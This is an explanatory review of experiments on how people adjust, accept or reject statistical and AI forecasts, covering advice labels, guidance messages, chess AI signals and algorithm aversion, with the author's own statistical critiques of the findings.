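High success rates for some kinds of adjustment are at least realistic. In KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a university summary of the team's earlier study of company forecasts, Hoberg says local knowledge can raise planners' odds of improving a forecast to more than 70%.

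### Forecasts that someone has already adjusted

Improvement probabilities aside, the planner's number also differs from the AI forecast because the supervisor knows that somebody has already thought about it. *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts* (Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence, 2008) tested whether that knowledge makes people leave a forecast alone. Its participants, like supervisors, came late in the forecasting process, but they could change the forecast to any number.

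In the first experiment, 86 business students at Bilkent University in Ankara each saw 18 charts of what they believed were weekly share prices. The researchers had generated the prices from a formula with a rising, falling or flat trend and either low or high random noise. After 25 weeks of data, the screen showed a statistical forecast for week 26, with a single number (the point forecast) and a range meant to contain the price 95% of the time (the interval forecast). Half the students read that these were original forecasts from state-of-the-art software. The rest read that an expert had reviewed and adjusted them. Both groups saw the same forecasts.

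Students changed point forecasts about equally often whether they were labelled "original" (73%) or "adjusted" (72%). Their changes were slightly larger for forecasts that an expert had supposedly adjusted (7.6% against 6.7%), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Only the results for intervals fitted the prediction, with students changing 84% of the "original" intervals and 79% of the "adjusted" ones.

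That 4-point difference in the interval judgments is weak evidence that the label mattered. It was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the test treated all 1,548 judgments as independent when each student had made 18 of them. Judgments by the same student are probably correlated, because some students adjust nearly everything and others very little. If that correlation were only 0.1, the true standard error would be about 1.6 times as large, and the test statistic would fall from 2.23 to about 1.4, well short of significance.

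The students thought the label mattered. In interviews afterwards, most of those who had received "original" forecasts said they would have changed adjusted ones less, and those who had received "adjusted" forecasts said they would probably have changed original ones more. Their treatment of the point forecasts shows no sign of this, so supervisors' own accounts of what would influence them may not be reliable. Students in the "adjusted" group also complained that the label was vague, because they did not know the original number or why anyone had changed it.

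The second experiment supplied that information. An expert in share prices reviewed the forecasts, changed the ones she thought needed it, and wrote down her reasons. Another 128 students then worked with her adjusted forecasts. Some also saw the original forecast, some her explanation, some both, and some neither.

| Shown with the adjusted forecast | Point forecasts changed | Average size of a change | Intervals changed | Final intervals containing the expected price |
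|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 7.4% | 88% | 86% |
| Original forecast | 77% | 6.1% | 85% | 93% |
| Explanation | 52% | 7.2% | 69% | 90% |
| Both | 57% | 7.1% | 65% | 95% |

Explanations greatly reduced how often students changed the point forecast, from about three quarters of the time to just over half. The same problem of repeated judgments applies here, but the effect would remain clearly significant even with a correlation of 0.5 between judgments by the same student.

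However, the expert's adjustments had made the forecasts slightly, but not significantly, less accurate. This is unsurprising, because the prices came from a formula that suited the statistical method but not her knowledge of real share prices. Her explanations therefore persuaded students to accept forecasts that were, if anything, slightly worse than the originals, and measuring only acceptance would have made the explanations look successful. The average error of the final point forecasts ranged from 10.6% to 12.2% across the four groups, with no significant differences.

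Students who saw the original forecast made smaller changes to the interval widths, and their final intervals contained the expected price more often. Students narrowed 48% of the intervals without the original and 39% with it, so they seem to have been too confident when they had nothing to compare the adjusted forecast with. Seeing the original did not make them change the point forecasts less often. In the interviews, no student described the extra forecast as a burden.

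Önkal and colleagues also asked the students who received explanations to rate each one. Students who saw only the explanation changed 40% of point forecasts when they rated it helpful, 71% when they thought it had no real value and 70% when they thought it misleading. Better explanations may have led students to accept more forecasts, but students may also have called an explanation helpful because they already agreed with the forecast. The researchers did not vary the quality of the explanations, so they could not separate these two possibilities.

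A supervisor normally sees the original forecast already, as one of the two options, but the planner's reason for changing it is more likely to be missing. Önkal and colleagues write that, in their experience, companies very commonly store both the original and adjusted forecasts but very rarely record why someone made the adjustment. Recording the reason would probably make supervisors accept more revisions, but whether that would improve the forecasts depends on the planner. A persuasive reason next to a low improvement probability could easily do harm.

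### Choosing is different from revising

The students changed most of the forecasts they saw, but a typical change was only about 7%, equivalent to moving a forecast of 100 bottles of iced tea to 107. A supervisor who has to choose between the AI's 100 and the planner's 130 can't make such a small adjustment. An explanation might persuade someone to stop making 3% corrections but have no effect on a choice between two numbers 30 bottles apart. The 52% and 77% in the table therefore can't be used to predict how often supervisors would accept a revision.

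Having to choose also rules out compromise. If the supervisor could average the two forecasts, the final forecast would be 115, which is closer than either 100 or 130 when sales are between 107.5 and 122.5 bottles. If sales fall outside the range from 100 to 130, the compromise's error is the average of the other two errors. In those weeks, a supervisor who picks the better forecast more than half the time would do better by choosing than by averaging, at least if the errors differ by similar amounts each week. How much a company loses by forbidding compromise therefore depends on how often sales fall between the two forecasts and how good its supervisors are at choosing.

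In *Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models*, De Baets and Harvey (2020) had 191 people select the statistical model they thought was performing best. The selected forecasts were more accurate than the average of the models' forecasts. People chose better when the models differed more in quality and when the data were less noisy.

This looks like evidence that salience helps, and it comes closest to offsetting the null result from Khosrowabadi and colleagues. But the two experiments measured different things. De Baets and Harvey varied the actual difference between the models, which people judged from visual records of past performance. Part of the benefit may be mechanical, because picking the better model improves accuracy more when the other one is much worse. Someone who picked the better model 70% of the time would gain more accuracy from a wide gap than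 from a narrow one, even if they were no better at choosing.

In their other experiment, 161 people made a forecast, received a model's forecast as advice, and could then revise their own. Better models influenced the final forecasts more, and people followed them more readily with experience. So people can use evidence of past performance in both kinds of task.

Someone who revises their own forecast has a position to defend, a disadvantage that a supervisor may escape. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this could matter, using more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgments from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews. In the usual arrangement, a person gives an answer, sees the AI system's answer and decides whether to switch. They compared this with a procedure in which the person and the AI system answer independently,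 and a second person settles any disagreement without seeing either answer.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the AI's advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: share who ended up agreeing with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: share who rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

When the AI disagreed with them, the people who saw its advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. That protected them from its mistakes, but the AI was right in these disagreements more often than not. Across all cases, the procedure with a second person was right about 4.5 percentage points more often. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

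On average, the second person seems to have done about as well as a rule of always siding with the AI, although the datasets varied. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Combined with the table, these rounded figures imply that people who saw the advice were right in about 52% of disagreements and the second person in about 62%. Always siding with the AI would also have been right in about 62% of disagreements.

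Like the second person, a supervisor has no earlier answer to defend, and so may be more willing than a planner to accept a good AI forecast. But the supervisor sees both forecasts and usually knows who produced them. A company could restore some independence by asking supervisors to write down their own estimate before seeing the forecasts, then using whichever forecast is closer to it. This is an extrapolation, because the judgments that Berger and colleagues analysed were not forecasts of quantities and nobody in the datasets acted as a tiebreaker. The researchers paired people's independent answers afterwards.

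How well the procedure works also depends on the tiebreaker's ability. Compared with receiving AI advice, weak first judges did 17 points better when the tiebreaker was a strong performer, but first judges at every skill level did slightly worse when the tiebreaker was a weak one. So giving the final say to the most senior person helps only if that person is also good at the task.

### Human and AI advice side by side

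Seeing an AI forecast alongside a human one may change how a supervisor judges the AI forecast. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), people forecast share prices and then revised their forecasts after receiving advice. Those who believed the advice came from a statistical method discounted it much more than those who believed identical advice came from a human expert. The researchers then gave people two pieces of advice. If both supposedly came from experts, or both from statistical methods, the label did not affect how much influence the advice had. If one supposedly came from each, people paid much more attention to the expert.

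Supervisors normally work under the last of these arrangements. If the same preference carries over, they will favour the planner's revision before they look at any guidance, which might explain some of the overoptimism in the central study. But the preference dates from a time when few people had used a good AI system, and newer results are less clear.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, by Liu and Sinchaisri, describes a forecasting game that 69 people played for a university course assignment. Participants acted as city managers and estimated quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. In each round they made a first forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. The advice supposedly came from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had scripted all of it.

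They fitted the final forecasts as a weighted average of the first forecast and the advice.

| Advice shown | Weight on own first forecast | Weight on company AI | Weight on personal AI | Weight on human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.35 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Personal AI | 0.45 | – | 0.55 | – |
| Human expert | 0.45 | – | – | 0.55 |
| Both AIs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 | – |

These figures show no sign of a preference for the human expert, but they are too imprecise to show that people preferred the company AI. The 95% intervals for the single-source weights are 0.42 to 0.79 for the company AI, 0.36 to 0.70 for the personal AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert. Everyone also saw the sources in the same order, on different tasks and for only two rounds each, so the company AI may have been paired with tasks that people found harder.

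The ranking even depends on the method of calculation. The participants' average weights of advice, mentioned earlier, were highest for the expert and lowest for the company AI. The fitted weights differ because large gaps dominate them. Suppose someone moves 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away, and does not move at all towards advice that is 10 units away. The simple average of the two weights is 0.4. The fitted weight is

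$$\frac{100 \times 80 + 10 \times 0}{100^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.79$$

The fitted weight is more informative about how people respond to an occasional large disagreement, and the simple average about how they respond in a typical round.

When both AIs appeared together, participants kept a weight of 0.35 on their own forecast, the same as with the company AI alone. The personal AI therefore seems to have reduced the influence of the company AI but not that of the participants' own judgment, although the comparison is again between different tasks. When supervisors can only choose between two forecasts, their own estimates can affect the result only by influencing which one they choose.

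In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 participants advice from AI systems on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each system was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with panels of three systems than with a single system, but panels of five brought no further gain. When the systems largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and one dissenting system reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement left people confused. The systems had learned from the same data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent advisers would have been. A similar problem arises when a planner sees the AI's forecast of 100 and settles on 103. The supervisor sees two forecasts that nearly agree, but the planner's number may contain hardly any independent evidence.

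Liu and Sinchaisri also tested whether one adviser can cancel out another's mistake. In some rounds, they set the company AI's advice as far from the right answer as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. If sales were going to be 110 and the personal AI forecast 130, the company AI would forecast 90, so anyone who averaged the two would be exactly right. Participants' average error was 24.9 with this advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so the advice may have had no effect.

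The offset failed to remove the error mainly because people kept some weight on their first forecast. Someone who started at 150 and used the fitted weights would end at about 122 (0.35 × 150 + 0.37 × 90 + 0.28 × 130), still 12 too high. The experiment is also artificial because the researchers knew the right answers when they set the advice. A planner doesn't know the right answer, but may still exaggerate a revision because they expect the supervisor to compromise. If the supervisor can only choose between the two forecasts, the planner no longer has that motive. But guidance by magnitude could create a new one, because if the screen shows that large increases usually help and small ones don't, a planner can make a revision look better by making it bigger.

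Another part of the game bears on whether supervisors would look at guidance. In ten rounds, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a code within a time limit. With a four-character code and ten seconds, they obtained the advice 51% of the time. With ten characters and eight seconds, they obtained it 20% of the time, and more than half of the attempts failed. The conditions came in a fixed order, so fatigue or boredom may explain part of the drop. Over the ten rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice and three obtained it every time. If a forecasting support system puts its improvement probabilities behind an extra screen, some supervisors may never open that screen, however salient or detailed the figures are.

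## Experiments that tell forecasters when to intervene

Guidance can't help people who never open it. Goodwin and colleagues avoided that problem in their 2011 experiment by requiring people to respond to the advice before they could continue.

The 130 participants were business students at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Each played a planner at a manufacturer that supplies supermarkets, saw 30 months of demand for one product, and then forecast the next 41 months one at a time. Each month the software showed a statistical forecast, which served as the AI forecast, and the planner either kept it or entered a different number. The statistical forecast did not account for upcoming promotions, because the researchers had removed the effects of past promotions from the data behind it.

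In 9 of the 41 months, a message board announced a promotion and gave the estimated extra sales from similar past promotions, such as 45 and 57 units. In 7 months, the board carried rumours and hunches. In one exchange, a sales manager had a gut feeling that sales would be slightly up, and an accountant recalled hearing something similar a year earlier, before sales fell. The other 25 months were ordinary.

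The control group of 44 people could adjust as they liked. For another 44, the software blocked small adjustments (below about 31 units if demand was fairly steady, 51 if it was erratic). The remaining 42 could make any adjustment, but received advice whenever they broke the researchers' rule, which was to adjust before promotions and at no other time. Anyone who tried to change the forecast in an ordinary or rumour month read that "any change you make to the forecast is likely to reduce accuracy". Anyone who left it alone before a promotion read "You are advised to consider adjusting the statistical forecast", because the forecast could not allow for the likely extra sales. In both cases, people had to press a button to confirm they were going against the advice.

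The control group's results show that the advice was sound. Their adjustments improved accuracy 21% of the time in ordinary months, 30% in rumour months and 83% before promotions. Guidance based on these figures would be very salient in the central study's sense, because the highest and lowest are 62 points apart and all three are well above or below 50%. But the participants were given the advice only in words, without the figures.

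### How people responded

People who tried to adjust the forecast in an ordinary month and read the warning still went ahead 77% of the time, compared with 78% in rumour months. People followed the advice to adjust before a promotion more often, but in only 48% of cases. Even so, the paper's counts show that the advice moved behaviour in the right direction.

| Share of forecasts adjusted in the end | Ordinary months | Rumour months | Promotion months |
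|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 21% | 51% | 76% |
| Small adjustments banned | 15% | 39% | 61% |
| Advice | 16% | 39% | 88% |

The ban and the advice discouraged unnecessary adjustments about equally. Before promotions, however, the ban also discouraged necessary adjustments, while the advice encouraged them.

The ban had a second bad effect. When the software rejected a small adjustment, people often entered a larger one instead. They did this 35% of the time in ordinary months, 67% in rumour months and 71% before promotions. Before promotions this mostly helped, because the forecasts needed large increases. In ordinary months, 26 of the 28 enlarged adjustments failed to improve the forecast.

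The average adjustment was 31% of the forecast under the ban, compared with 23% in the control group and 17% in the advice group. Part of the ban's effect comes from removing small adjustments, which would raise the average even if nobody made their other adjustments larger.

Because the researchers had generated the demand figures themselves, they could compare each forecast with demand before they added random noise. That way, nobody gained or lost by luck. These are the mean absolute percentage errors (MAPE) on that measure:

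| | Ordinary months | Rumour months | Promotion months | All months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecast, never adjusted | 19.6% | 22.4% | 30.2% | 22.4% |
| Control | 22.9% | 26.3% | 22.7% | 23.4% |
| Small adjustments banned | 24.7% | 33.5% | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Advice | 22.8% | 25.4% | 23.5% | 23.4% |

The ban made forecasts significantly worse than the control group's, and the advice made no difference overall. No group beat the untouched statistical forecast. The control group cut the error by 7.5 points in months before a promotion, but there were only 9 of those, and it raised the error by more than 3 points in the other 32.

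Goodwin and colleagues found no significant benefit from advice when they measured error against demand without the noise. They treat this as the proper test because they did not expect anyone to forecast the noise. With the noise included, the advice group had a lower error than the control group (22.4% against 25.1%), but that comparison is hard to reconcile with the table. Noise should normally make errors larger, yet the ban group's error falls from 27.1% without noise to 25.4% with it.

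### Why better decisions did not produce better forecasts

Following the advice could have reduced forecast errors. If the control group had left the forecast alone in the 32 months without a promotion and kept their own forecasts for the other 9, their average error would have been about 20.8% instead of 23.4%. The advice group achieved none of this 2.6-percentage-point improvement.

This is mostly because they overrode the warnings. In ordinary months, the advice lowered the share of adjusted forecasts by only about 5 percentage points, and the error hardly changed. The people who followed the advice may also have been those planning small, fairly harmless changes.

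Before promotions, the advice group adjusted more often than the control group and still did slightly worse, though not significantly so. The message told them to consider an adjustment but not how large to make it. Unprompted adjustments improved the forecast 80% of the time, compared with 61% (25 of 41) for adjustments made only after the message. The advice group also made the smallest adjustments on average, so some of them may have raised the promotion forecasts too little, although that average covers all three kinds of month.

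A supervisor who picks between two finished forecasts doesn't have this problem, because the planner has already set the size of the adjustment. Advice on whether to intervene could therefore be more useful to a supervisor than it was to these students. The advice would have to account for the size of the planner's revision, since a promotion can justify adding 50 units but not 150.

The rumour months are also less clear-cut than the warning implied. In four of the seven, the rumours pointed in one direction, and that direction was right 62.5% of the time, so a small enough adjustment that way should have helped more often than it hurt. The control group's adjustments in rumour months helped only 30% of the time, partly because the rumours in the other three months were contradictory and probably also because people adjusted too much. The warning was right about the adjustments people tended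 to make, but it also ruled out the small ones that the rumours sometimes justified.

### Why people overrode the advice

Goodwin and colleagues checked whether some students had not tried. Ten had lowered the forecast before at least four of the nine promotions, when an increase was the obvious choice, and two had never adjusted anything. The researchers found similar results when they removed all twelve.

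The researchers offered three explanations and leaned towards the third. People may dislike advice they didn't ask for. They may resent a challenge to a decision they have already made. Or they may give a short, dry message less weight than their own reasons, especially when those reasons come from a colourful rumour. One manager in the experiment mentioned a forecast of heavy rain, admitted that such forecasts might be unreliable, and concluded that "rain will hit our sales". Goodwin and colleagues suggest that such remarks are far more salient, meaning vivid, than a terse warning, and compare this with people's habit of ignoring base rates in favour of anecdotes.

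The paper cites as evidence that people ignored the advice most often in rumour months, but the rates were 77.9% in rumour months and 77.2% in ordinary ones. With 149 and 224 decisions respectively, the true difference could easily be anywhere from −8 to +9 points, even if each decision were independent. Rumours clearly made people want to adjust, since the share who tried rose from 21% to 51%. But people who wanted to adjust were about equally likely to reject the advice with or without a rumour.

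That comparison doesn't refute the explanation either. People who want to change a forecast in a month with no news may be unusually sure that they've spotted a pattern, whereas rumours also tempt people who normally leave the forecast alone. If those people are easier to dissuade, they should have dropped their changes more often after the warning, and perhaps the rumour kept them from doing so. A proper test would show the same rumour with a dull warning and with a vivid one, but this experiment used only one wording.

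*Navigating AI Convergence in Human–AI Teams* offers some support for the idea that people resist unrequested advice. It reports that people doing facial recognition tasks were more likely to accept AI advice when they had chosen to receive it. However, the students thought company forecasters would find the ban more acceptable than the advice (3.35 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). A ban is more of an imposition than a message that anyone can dismiss with a button, so dislike of being imposed on can't fully explain resistance to the advice.

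Timing has the best outside evidence of any explanation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, cites earlier findings that people accept recommendations less when they have already made a first decision. Its own participants sometimes made the wrong decision despite receiving a correct recommendation. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (2025), Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul asked players at chess tournaments to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their evaluations after advice from a stronger or weaker player. Good advice could have narrowed the gap between strong and weak players but didn't, partly because weaker players lost more by sticking to their first evaluation.

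People followed the advice to adjust about twice as often as the advice not to. Timing and imposition don't explain the difference, because both messages came uninvited and after a first decision. But the advice to adjust was supported by facts on the same screen, which announced the promotion and showed what earlier ones had added. The advice not to adjust came with no evidence that a planner could check. Following it also meant abandoning an idea of their own, while the advice to adjust involved something they had perhaps not thought about.

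Goodwin and colleagues point out that if people resent having their decisions challenged, giving them advice before they decide would help. Software for supervisors could easily do this by showing the guidance alongside the two forecasts, before the supervisor picks one.

### Asking for a reason

An earlier experiment got better results without giving any advice. Goodwin (2000) tried three ways of getting people to use statistical forecasts more sensibly when special events disturbed the usual pattern. One made the statistical forecast the default, so that people had to ask to change it. Another required them to record a reason for each change. Both led to better use of the forecasts and better accuracy. The third, asking people how much to add or subtract instead of for a new forecast, was less successful.

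According to the later paper by Goodwin and colleagues, requiring a reason significantly reduced unnecessary adjustments without discouraging useful ones. Even asking "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced unnecessary changes. Neither the ban nor the advice tested in 2011 improved accuracy as much. Asking for a reason probably works because a planner who knows about a promotion can easily say so, while one who has seen a pattern in random noise has to put it into words and may find it unconvincing. The request also makes no claim that the planner could dispute.

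In the later experiment, the advice group had to press an extra button before going against the advice, a small obstacle of the kind that worked in 2000. Some of the fall in unnecessary adjustments may have come from this interruption rather than from the content of the message. A fourth group that saw only a neutral "Are you sure?" would have separated the two effects.

The same devices would suit a supervisor's screen. It could make the AI forecast the default and require the supervisor to give a reason for choosing the planner's revision. The reason might be most useful if only the supervisor saw it, or if others saw it only alongside the record of how such revisions have turned out. This is because Önkal and colleagues found that explanations make other people more willing to accept an adjusted forecast even when the adjustment hasn't improved it.

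### Facts or instructions

The messages in the 2011 experiment were suggestive guidance, meaning recommendations. In the 1996 experiments in *On the effectiveness of decisional guidance*, suggestive guidance worked better on the simpler task and informative guidance worked better on the more complex one. On the complex task, people with informative guidance also did better than a group that worked with pencil and paper and had no computer support, but people with suggestive guidance did not differ significantly from that group.

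These experiments studied how people work out what a problem consists of, before they choose between options, and the two tasks presumably differed in more than complexity. Still, if the pattern held for forecasting, short recommendations should have suited the ordinary and promotion months, where the right rule fits in one sentence. But people overrode the warning in the ordinary months more than three quarters of the time, so an easy task isn't enough to make suggestive guidance work.

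A more recent paper, *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025), draws a slightly different distinction between two kinds of guidance. An attention signal marks a decision as important but leaves the choice open, while an action signal specifies what to do. The experiment used chess, where computers are so strong that their advice is almost always right and the quality of every move is easy to measure. About 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with official master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI system revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others it only marked those moments as critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

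Both signals led to better results than no help. Action signals improved the marked move most, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the unguided moves that followed. Attention signals improved the marked move less, but play afterwards got better. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* reports that expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone. Weaker players got less, and often needed more explicit help.

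The later mistakes could have two causes, and the second mostly doesn't apply to forecasting. The first, which Poulidis and colleagues emphasise, is reduced effort: players stopped calculating and lost track of the game. One participant admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the signals. A supervisor who works through 200 products, with recommendations on 20 of them, could lose concentration in the same way. The second is that a chess computer's best move may lead to a position that the player would never have chosen and doesn't know how to handle. In forecasting, accepting the AI's number for iced tea doesn't usually make the number for lemonade any harder to judge.

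Thinking for longer is also more useful in chess than in supervising forecasts. Everything relevant to a chess move is on the board, so a player who thinks for longer has a fair chance of finding the best one. A supervisor who looks at two forecasts for longer learns nothing more about next week's sales. The flag is useful if it prompts the supervisor to call the planner or check whether the promotion is still going ahead. If there is nothing to find out, the flag may only encourage the kind of unnecessary intervention that made the students' forecasts worse in ordinary months.

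A chess program can identify the moments when one move is much better than the rest. For a supervisor, the equivalent moment to flag would probably be a large revision with about a 50% chance of improving the forecast, because a small piece of news could settle the choice and a mistake would be serious. If the revision has a 10% or 90% chance of helping instead, the supervisor has less to gain from investigating, and a plain recommendation would save time.

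Medical evidence is more favorable to recommendations. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians who saw a recommended treatment made the optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw a list of options to avoid. Following every recommendation would have produced the optimal choice in less than a third of cases, so the physicians must have rejected many of the bad ones. Neither form of advice was significantly better than no AI advice, although the recommended treatment came close.

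The poor results for "options to avoid" resemble those for the warning against adjusting, which people followed less than half as often as the advice to adjust. In medicine, ruling out one treatment still leaves several others, but a supervisor has only two options, so a designer could replace "don't use the revision" with "use the AI forecast" without changing the instruction. It would take another experiment to find out whether people would follow the positive wording more often.

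### Whether people learn from the guidance

The 2011 advice apparently taught people very little. It appeared less often over the 41 months, which could suggest learning, but the control group's unnecessary adjustments in ordinary months also fell, and the advice group's forecasts were no more accurate late in the experiment than early on.

The researchers found a large effect on learning in chess. Three members of the same team gave more than 200 chess-club students a 12-week training programme, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. All the students received attention signals at key positions. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, adds that after each of these moves the software either confirmed that the student had found the best move or revealed it with an explanation. Half the students could also press a button to see the best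 move whenever they wanted.

Students without the button improved by 64%, compared with 30% for students with it. Those with the button played better during training, because they had more help, but did worse in tests without it. They also completed 24% fewer training games. They pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and eleven times in the last, although they knew they were relying on it too much. More skilled players were no better protected than beginners. The results do not show how much the attention signals taught, because both groups had them.

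This is some evidence against giving guidance only when people ask for it. People may resist advice less when they have requested it, but these students requested it so often that they learned less than half as much.

The students also had feedback that forecasters lack, because a chess program can check immediately, and almost without error, whether a move was the best one. In the control group of the 2011 experiment, about one adjustment in five helped even in ordinary months. A planner who rightly leaves the forecast alone in such a month will therefore sometimes find that an adjustment would have helped, and could wrongly conclude from that month's sales that they should have made it.

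## Experiments that show how accurate the forecasts have been

A planner can easily misjudge an AI forecast from one month's sales and is less likely to do so with a longer record. Suppose the AI forecast is closer to actual sales than the planner's in 60% of weeks, and each week is independent. Over ten weeks, the planner still has about a 17% chance of being closer in more weeks than the AI, and a 20% chance of a tie. Over 100 weeks, the planner's chance of being ahead is below 2%. A forecasting support system can show this record one result at a time or as a summary figure, and people seem to respond quite differently to these formats.

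Experience alone does not teach people to use a good forecast. *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts* (Lim and O'Connor, 1995) reports three experiments in which people made a forecast, saw a statistical one, and could then revise their own. The benefit of revising depended on how reliable the statistical forecast was and on the seasonal pattern in the data. People found it hard to put less weight on their own forecasts, and this got worse over time. Decision support did not improve their performance.

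People can give their own forecast too much weight and still gain from revising it. In *Interactive Judgemental Adjustment of Initial Forecasts with forecasting Support Systems* (1999), postgraduate students did a similar task with real data, and their revisions improved on their first estimates whether or not the extra forecast was reliable. Suppose a planner forecasts 130 bottles, sees the AI's forecast of 100 and settles on 120, and the shop sells 105. The revision cut the planner's error from 25 to 15, but accepting the AI forecast would have cut it to 5. A planner who compares only the errors of their own two forecasts will conclude that the revision worked, which may be one reason people keep giving their own forecasts too much weight.

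### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The participants in those experiments could compromise. In *Algorithm Aversion*, the paper that gave the phenomenon its name, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) made people commit to a single source, which is closer to what a supervisor does.

In the first of five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They predicted past business students' percentile rank among their classmates from facts such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. Another group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the true results, a third saw both records, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for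 each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

Relying on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own predictions. But the model's forecasts came within five percentiles of the actual result less than one time in five, so anyone who watched it saw many misses.

People who had seen the model's results chose it less often, even if they had also seen that their own errors were larger. Three other studies repeated the comparison. In one, the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions. In the other two, people recruited online ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and the model's error was about half of theirs. The estimates below show roughly how much seeing both the model's results and their own reduced the share of people who chose the model. They are based on the paper's test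 statistics, assume that about half of the participants chose the model overall, and are rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

| Task and alternative to the model | Participants | How much larger the human errors were | Fall in share choosing the model | Fall among those who saw the model do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students, own predictions | 361 | 15% | 40 points | 35 points |
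| Business students, another person's predictions | 354 | 15% | 25 points | 15 points |
| Airline passengers, own predictions | 410 | 97% | 15 points | 10 points |
| Airline passengers, repeat study | 1,036 | 90% | 15 points | 10 points |

The last column matters because a short record can be misleading. In the first study, about a third of the people who saw both records did not see the model do better, so it was reasonable for them to choose their own forecasts. The others did see the model do better, but still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. That difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies, but not in the smaller airline study.

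The aversion was much weaker in the airline studies, where the model was far more accurate. This is some evidence that a wide gap in accuracy reduces aversion, but those studies also used a different task, different people and one paid prediction instead of ten. Aversion also seems weaker when people choose between the model and someone else's judgment, as a supervisor does.

A smaller aversion can still be expensive. If the share choosing the better source falls by $\Delta s$, the average error rises by

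$$\Delta s \times (\text{human error} - \text{model error})$$

In the first study, the loss was about 1.8 percentiles (0.40 × 4.5), and the model's average error was 22 percentiles. In the larger airline study, the loss was about 0.6 ranks (0.15 × 4.0), and the average error was 4.3 ranks. The loss was therefore greater relative to the model's error in the airline study, even though a smaller share of people rejected the model.

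### Why the model lost out

In the larger airline study, people who had seen neither record expected the model to give the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it got 6 right. People who had seen both records expected 16, which was closer, so part of their disappointment was justified.

Participants had been just as unrealistic about human forecasters, expecting 17 exact ranks when the true figure was about 2. Seeing both records cut that expectation to 9 but left their confidence in the human predictions almost unchanged. They also knew that the model was more accurate than they were. On average they estimated its typical error at 6.5 ranks, which was about two ranks too high, and their own at 8.3, which was accurate. Those who turned away from the model therefore seem to have compared it with what they had hoped for, when they should have compared it with the human alternative.

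In the first study, people with no experience of either forecaster had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.0 against 2.7 on a five-point scale). Those who had seen both records had about equal confidence in the two. Across the five studies, most people with equal confidence in both chose the human, so seeing the model's record could lead people to reject it even if they didn't trust it less than the human.

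Participants also thought that people learn from their mistakes better than the model does. One study offers a simple check, because all 206 people in it saw both records. Their average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles over the first 15 predictions to 28.6 over the next ten, so the feedback made very little difference to their accuracy.

The same study varied how people earned their bonus. People paid for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than those paid according to average error. The generous target raised their confidence in their own predictions but not in the model's. A screen that counts every forecast within 20% of sales as a success could similarly raise a weak planner's confidence in their own forecasts.

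Later research has narrowed the finding. The 2015 studies did not let people adjust the model's forecasts. In the same team's follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, being able to do so weakened the aversion. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* by You, Yang and Li (2022) reports five experiments in which people mostly followed an algorithm's advice more closely than identical advice from a human, a pattern researchers call algorithm appreciation.

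People's stated preferences for human or algorithmic advice may have little effect on how they use it. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, people who forecast geopolitical events said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but these preferences did not affect how much the advice changed their forecasts. That depended mainly on how far the advice was from what they already believed.

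Algorithm aversion is therefore narrower than a general dislike of algorithms. The 2015 result is about people who, like many supervisors, see an algorithm make a mistake and then have to choose between using it unchanged and not using it at all.

### Why feedback seemed to work in both directions

The 2015 tasks were cue-based, meaning people predicted each case from several facts about it. Demand forecasting usually starts from a time series, the past values of the quantity being forecast, such as weekly sales of iced tea. In cue-based tasks, people preferred algorithms until they received outcome feedback (the true results), and then preferred human judgment. Studies of time-series tasks seemed to conflict with this, as they had reported the opposite pattern.

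Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the two sets of studies also used different tasks. In the cue-based studies, people chose between a human forecast and an algorithm's, while in the time-series studies they received the algorithm's forecast as advice and researchers measured how far they moved their own forecasts towards it.

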